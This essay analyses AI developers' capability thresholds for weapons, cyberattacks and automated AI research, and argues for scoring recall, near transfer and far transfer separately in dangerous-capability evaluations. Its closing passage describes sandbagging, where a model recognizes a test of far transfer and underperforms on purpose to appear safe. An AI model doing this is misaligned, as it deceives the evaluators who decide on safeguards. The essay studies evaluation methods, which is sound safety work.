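OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier to follow. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with Critical capability creates a real risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It requires them for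 a Critical model even during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates "non-novel" from "novel" chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and the policy's web page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026).

| Threshold for weapons | Who gets help | Threat | Compared with |
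|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | New, or also known if the model works alone | Not specified |
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Known | Not specified |
| Anthropic, novel | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New, and as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

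Both companies pair beginners with known threats and experts with new ones, but the other two pairings are also possible. An expert could use a model to make a known weapon more easily. Chan and colleagues expect groups with specialists and advanced equipment to gain proportionally less from a model, but warn that even a modest gain by such a group could matter more. A beginner could also make a new weapon if the model did nearly all the work.

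OpenAI's Critical threshold partly covers the beginner's case. A model also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. Regulated threats are already known, so a model could reach the threshold this way without inventing anything.

Known hazards are also hard to separate from new ones. Chan and colleagues worry about AI tools that rewrite a known hazard so that it does the same harm but its DNA sequence no longer resembles the original. DNA suppliers' screening programs could miss the rewritten version because they mostly look for sequences similar to those of known hazards.

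Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons, so that a team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this wording leaves out other ways a model could help. For example, a model might help a team try far more designs even if it couldn't match any specialist's judgment. According to an article on the brokerage Webull's site, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did not conclude that its models could replace this expertise. The report rated the risks from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones.

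Other frameworks put less weight on novelty. Meta distinguishes medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill from high-impact weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.

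The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it define their own risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The code's description of weapons risk covers both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact, so developers have to consider both beginners and experts.

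#### New attacks on computers

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies when given only a general goal. OpenAI considers new operations the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

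On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold.

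*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still used the 2025 definition when it rated Astra in September.

An unknown flaw is new in OpenAI's sense, but it may closely resemble a published one. In that case, finding it would be near transfer, as in Google's variant searches with Big Sleep. Astra's rating shows that a model can reach a Critical threshold without evidence that it applies solutions from distant fields.

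### An argument for separate scores

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's asks for separate scores for recall, near transfer and far transfer. The case for reporting them has to combine the frameworks with the research on transfer. The following is a reconstruction, not an argument that either company makes:

1. A capability threshold concerns a particular harm that a model makes easier for a particular kind of actor.
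2. Making a known threat takes recall and near transfer, while making a new one takes far transfer.
3. A score that mixes the three can overstate or understate the risk.
4. Developers should therefore report the three separately.

#### Who the model is helping

Nearly every weapons threshold in the frameworks specifies an actor, which directly supports the first premise. Chan and colleagues go further and recommend that developers report uplift separately for each group of users. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighboring fields may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

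How much the model has to do unprompted also depends on the actor. Hints sharply improved the results of Gick and Holyoak's students, and those of Astra in the laboratory decisions that Reilly and colleagues studied. Someone who knows a field well can supply such a hint, but a beginner usually can't. A model's failure to retrieve useful cases without a hint therefore protects mainly against misuse by beginners.

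This objection changes how to test for each threshold, though it does not refute the first premise. A test for OpenAI's High threshold should include runs without hints, because a beginner may have none to give. A test for Critical should include the hints that an expert would plausibly give. A developer who tested for both without hints could overestimate how far a model is from Critical, because the experts whom that threshold describes are the people most able to make up for weak retrieval.

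Experts may not be able to supply the idea, though, if a new threat depends on a solution from a distant field. Gentner and colleagues found with their stories that people rarely think of such distant cases unprompted, and expertise in weapons doesn't help much if the useful case comes from another subject.

#### Do new threats require far transfer?

The second premise is the weakest. It is mostly right about known threats, since following a published method takes recall and adjusting it to different equipment takes near transfer. But people and machines also make new things without borrowing from distant fields.

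Chan and colleagues describe a drug-design program that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed its goal, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including both known agents and new ones. The program ran the same search in the opposite direction and did not need an idea from outside chemistry.

They also describe complete genomes that the DNA models Evo and Evo 2 generated for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen worked in the laboratory. Their sequences were substantially new, but the researchers had started from one known phage. A later study also found that Evo 2's working designs stay close to known sequences. Nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that passed laboratory tests, so the phages show only that new biological designs can come from near transfer.

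The same lesson applies to computer security. The attack on HAWK was new, but a long search with familiar methods was enough to find it.

A better version of the second premise is that known threats require recall and near transfer, while new threats require solutions that nobody has stored. A model can reach those solutions by near transfer, far transfer or search. A high score for far transfer is a reason to worry about new threats, because far transfer widens the range of ideas a model can use, but a low score does not rule them out, because the model may still reach them by near transfer or search.

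Web access weakens the second premise further, since a model can look up facts it has not memorized. As O'Brien and colleagues noted, the model adds little if it only finds a page its user could have found. It adds retrieval if the user would not have known what to search for, and near transfer if the user could not have adapted the page to the problem.

To meet OpenAI's High threshold, a model has to help a beginner more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would, and those tools included search engines. Reciting an easily found document does not meet that standard, but finding the right document among thousands, explaining it and correcting the beginner's mistakes might.

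#### How a mixed score misleads

Suppose a fictional model succeeds at 98% of steps that require recall or near transfer and 5% of those that require far transfer. A test in which nine tenths of the items are of the routine kind gives it

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 89%

Now suppose that a new threat takes nine routine steps and one idea from a distant field, and that every step must succeed. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of completing the project alone is

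0.98⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 4%

The score of 89% greatly overstates what the model can do alone. If an expert supplies the distant idea, the chance of success rises to 0.98⁹, or about 83%, and the score no longer looks misleading.

A different test can have the opposite fault. If half of its items require far transfer, the same model scores only about 52%, but its chance of completing a known project with ten routine steps is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A developer who used the 52% score to judge whether beginners could produce known threats would badly underestimate the risk.

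The percentages are illustrative, because real steps are not independent and people can repeat a failed one. The example shows only that the same average can correspond to very different risks, depending on the project and who is using the model.

A memorized recipe does as much harm as one the model works out, so reporting recall separately shouldn't mean treating it as less dangerous. If a memorized procedure is all a beginner needs, a model that recites it reliably may be more dangerous than one that works out a slightly wrong version.

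Recall matters less when the recipe is easy to find without a model. This follows from measuring uplift, and it applies to reasoned answers too, since a model that derives what anyone could find in a textbook adds no more than one that recites it. A developer can use the separate recall score to see where the answers came from, but measuring how much they add requires a comparison with what people could do without the model.

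#### Measuring the outcome instead

Another objection to this conclusion is that uplift trials measure the outcome directly. A threshold concerns what people can do with a model, so it should not matter whether their success came from recall or far transfer. When a trial tests the relevant actors on a close substitute for the relevant harm, its result should outweigh a set of transfer scores.

Few trials meet that description. Laboratory trials are slow, and the one at Active Site was outdated by the time it ended and too small to rule out a large effect. It also tested only beginners, on steps modeled on known methods. A trial matching Anthropic's novel threshold would need well-funded teams of recent PhDs to try to design a new weapon, and no responsible developer could let them finish.

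Transfer scores can help extend a trial's result to people and models it did not cover. Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the beginners' failure at Active Site to bad advice on a computer-based step, so they could check whether newer models still gave that advice. They could not have done this with only a single success rate for the whole trial.

Chan and colleagues recommend a different breakdown, with separate measures for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. These categories follow the stages of a project, and any of them can involve recall or transfer. A weak result in troubleshooting shows that the model gives too little help at that stage, and varying the hints would show whether it lacks the remedy or only fails to produce it without a hint.

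#### The case for counting any success

A cautious developer could treat every correct answer as dangerous, whatever its source. OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out Critical capability. Anthropic adopted a related principle in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

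A simple calculation supports this approach. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p the probability that the safeguards prevent it. They are worth adopting when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of safeguards, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify them. Few tests of transfer are precise enough to show that the probability is below 0.1%, so developers should rarely forgo safeguards altogether on the basis of such tests.

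However, the calculation doesn't determine which safeguards to use. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and restrictions on a model can also block legitimate researchers. A developer can count any success when deciding whether to act, and still use the separate scores to choose safeguards. Reporting the scores separately would be harmful only if a developer used doubts about the source of an answer as an excuse to ignore the answer.

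### Thresholds for AI research

Thresholds for AI that does AI research fit the argument less well, because they mostly concern the speed of progress rather than a particular weapon. They also depend heavily on the developer's own use of the model, and the developer has many experts who can supply hints.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is an agent that is better than human research scientists, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

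Anthropic's threshold can also be met in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress could double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

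These alternatives call for different abilities. Replacing every researcher requires a model to do the inventive part of the work as well as the routine part, whereas faster progress might not. Suppose a model speeds up a share s of research work by a factor a, and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / a)

If the model does its share ten times as fast, it has to take over about 56% of the work to double the pace of research, and about 89% to increase it fivefold. If more than half of research consists of routine programming, running experiments and adapting known methods, near transfer could be enough to double the pace.

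The formula assumes that nothing else limits progress. But experiments also need computing power, and a faster researcher may only wait longer for it. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The required shares could therefore be higher, or no share might be enough.

In Epoch AI's test, agents that had not seen a recent training method failed to invent an equally good one. That result counts against the claim that current models could replace all of a company's researchers, since some of them invent methods. It is weak evidence about whether the same models could double the pace of progress by doing the rest of the research work faster.

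Anthropic no longer relies mainly on tests for this threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A July revision clarified that research must actually accelerate, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by the same amount.

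On November 10, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rests on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because Mythos 5.2 could fall short of the threshold by itself even if Anthropic's overall pace of research, including the models it expects, meets it.

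METR is more cautious about the earlier models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to private data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Separate transfer scores would not settle this disagreement, since the threshold depends on the pace of progress across a whole company, but they could help explain that pace. If a model mainly saves time on routine work, people still have to supply the new ideas, and the formula limits the speedup to 1 / (1 − s). If the model also supplies ideas, s can increase, which raises the limit.

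### Whether to filter the training data

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is most useful against verbatim recall, because a model can't reproduce a document it wasn't trained on. It also works against near transfer if the filter removes the variants along with the original. O'Brien and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter biology exam.

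Semantic duplicates make the second task much harder, because filters that match shared wording miss most of them. A broad keyword filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used should catch more duplicates, but it also removes more harmless science.

A filter of this kind can do little against far transfer, because the useful case might come from any field and need not mention biology or weapons. To prevent a model from applying the general's plan to a weapon, the filter would have to remove stories about fortresses, textbooks on radiotherapy and every other example of convergence.

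Filtering also cannot stop a user from putting the missing material in the prompt. A developer worried about experts with their own documents therefore has to control what the model does with hazardous text, for example by screening questions and answers. Anthropic plans to do this for its novel threshold by applying protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. The range has to be wider because questions about a new threat may look like ordinary research and not match anything on a list of known dangers.

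A developer whose tests show that a model relies mainly on recall has good reason to start by filtering the training data. If the model still succeeds on new problems after filtering, the developer should expect screening, limits on access and monitoring to help more. OpenAI has monitored all the agent software that runs Astra, including during training and testing.

### How soon a later model may cross

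A forecast also depends on why the current model falls short. If the model lacks a fact, the next model may have that fact as soon as someone publishes it and a developer includes it in the training data. The change could happen suddenly and without any improvement in reasoning. Epoch AI's later agents probably gained access to the recent training method this way.

If a model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it, the system could cross a threshold without a new model. Somebody could write software that prompts the model to look for similar cases, or connect it to a database. Chan and colleagues note that such software can raise a system's capability above that of the model alone. A developer should therefore treat a large gain from a general hint as a warning that the model is closer to the threshold than its unprompted score suggests.

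A failure to map a case that is already in the prompt can disappear within a few generations of models, even though it looks more lasting because a reminder doesn't help. GPT-5.4 had little trouble with the scrambled-alphabet letter-string puzzles that GPT-4 had failed, although these puzzles are much simpler than weapons research.

Developers once tried to express the distance to a threshold as a number. Anthropic's early policy used a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The company dropped the requirement in 2024 because testing was not advanced enough to predict the size of the buffer confidently. Scores for each kind of transfer would not make that prediction possible either, but developers could use them to see which changes to watch for.

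### When a failed test is reassuring

A model can fail a task for reasons that matter to some users but not others. The table uses the three cues from the crossed design, along with web search, to show which users a developer should worry about after a failure.

| Result | Who is still likely to get help |
|---|---|
| Fails alone, succeeds with a general hint | Anyone who thinks to ask for similar cases |
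| Fails with a general hint, succeeds with the relevant case in the prompt | People who know or can find the case |
| Fails offline, succeeds with web search | Anyone who can connect the model to the web |
| Fails even with the case, tools and many attempts | Few people, until a better model or better software appears |

The last row describes the most reassuring case. Meta's test on ten practice computers came close to this case for the security skills it covered, because the models failed even with help at every step they missed. But the models had only basic tools and 15 minutes for each attempt. Meta also did not retrain them for harmful use, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The failures are less reassuring about a user who has that expertise.

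Developers can also make a model look weaker by testing it badly. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Both techniques can turn a failure into a success, so a report of a failed test needs to list the help the model received.

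Brent and McKelvey warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that weak benchmarks and overestimates of the hands-on skill required can create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Jia and colleagues also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In their view, a model's failure to invent anything new is little reassurance, because a beginner with a known method may be dangerous enough.

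The Active Site trial gives some support to the other side, since very few beginners completed the whole sequence with or without a model. However, a low completion rate among 153 people does not show that nobody in a much larger population would succeed. Failures on known threats, where one determined person may be enough, should therefore reassure developers less than failures on threats that would need a rare team and a new idea.

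A model might also fail on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework then requires either a test method that overcomes this behavior or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Scoring each kind of transfer separately does not solve the problem, because a model that recognizes a test of far transfer could underperform on those items alone and appear safe with respect to new threats.
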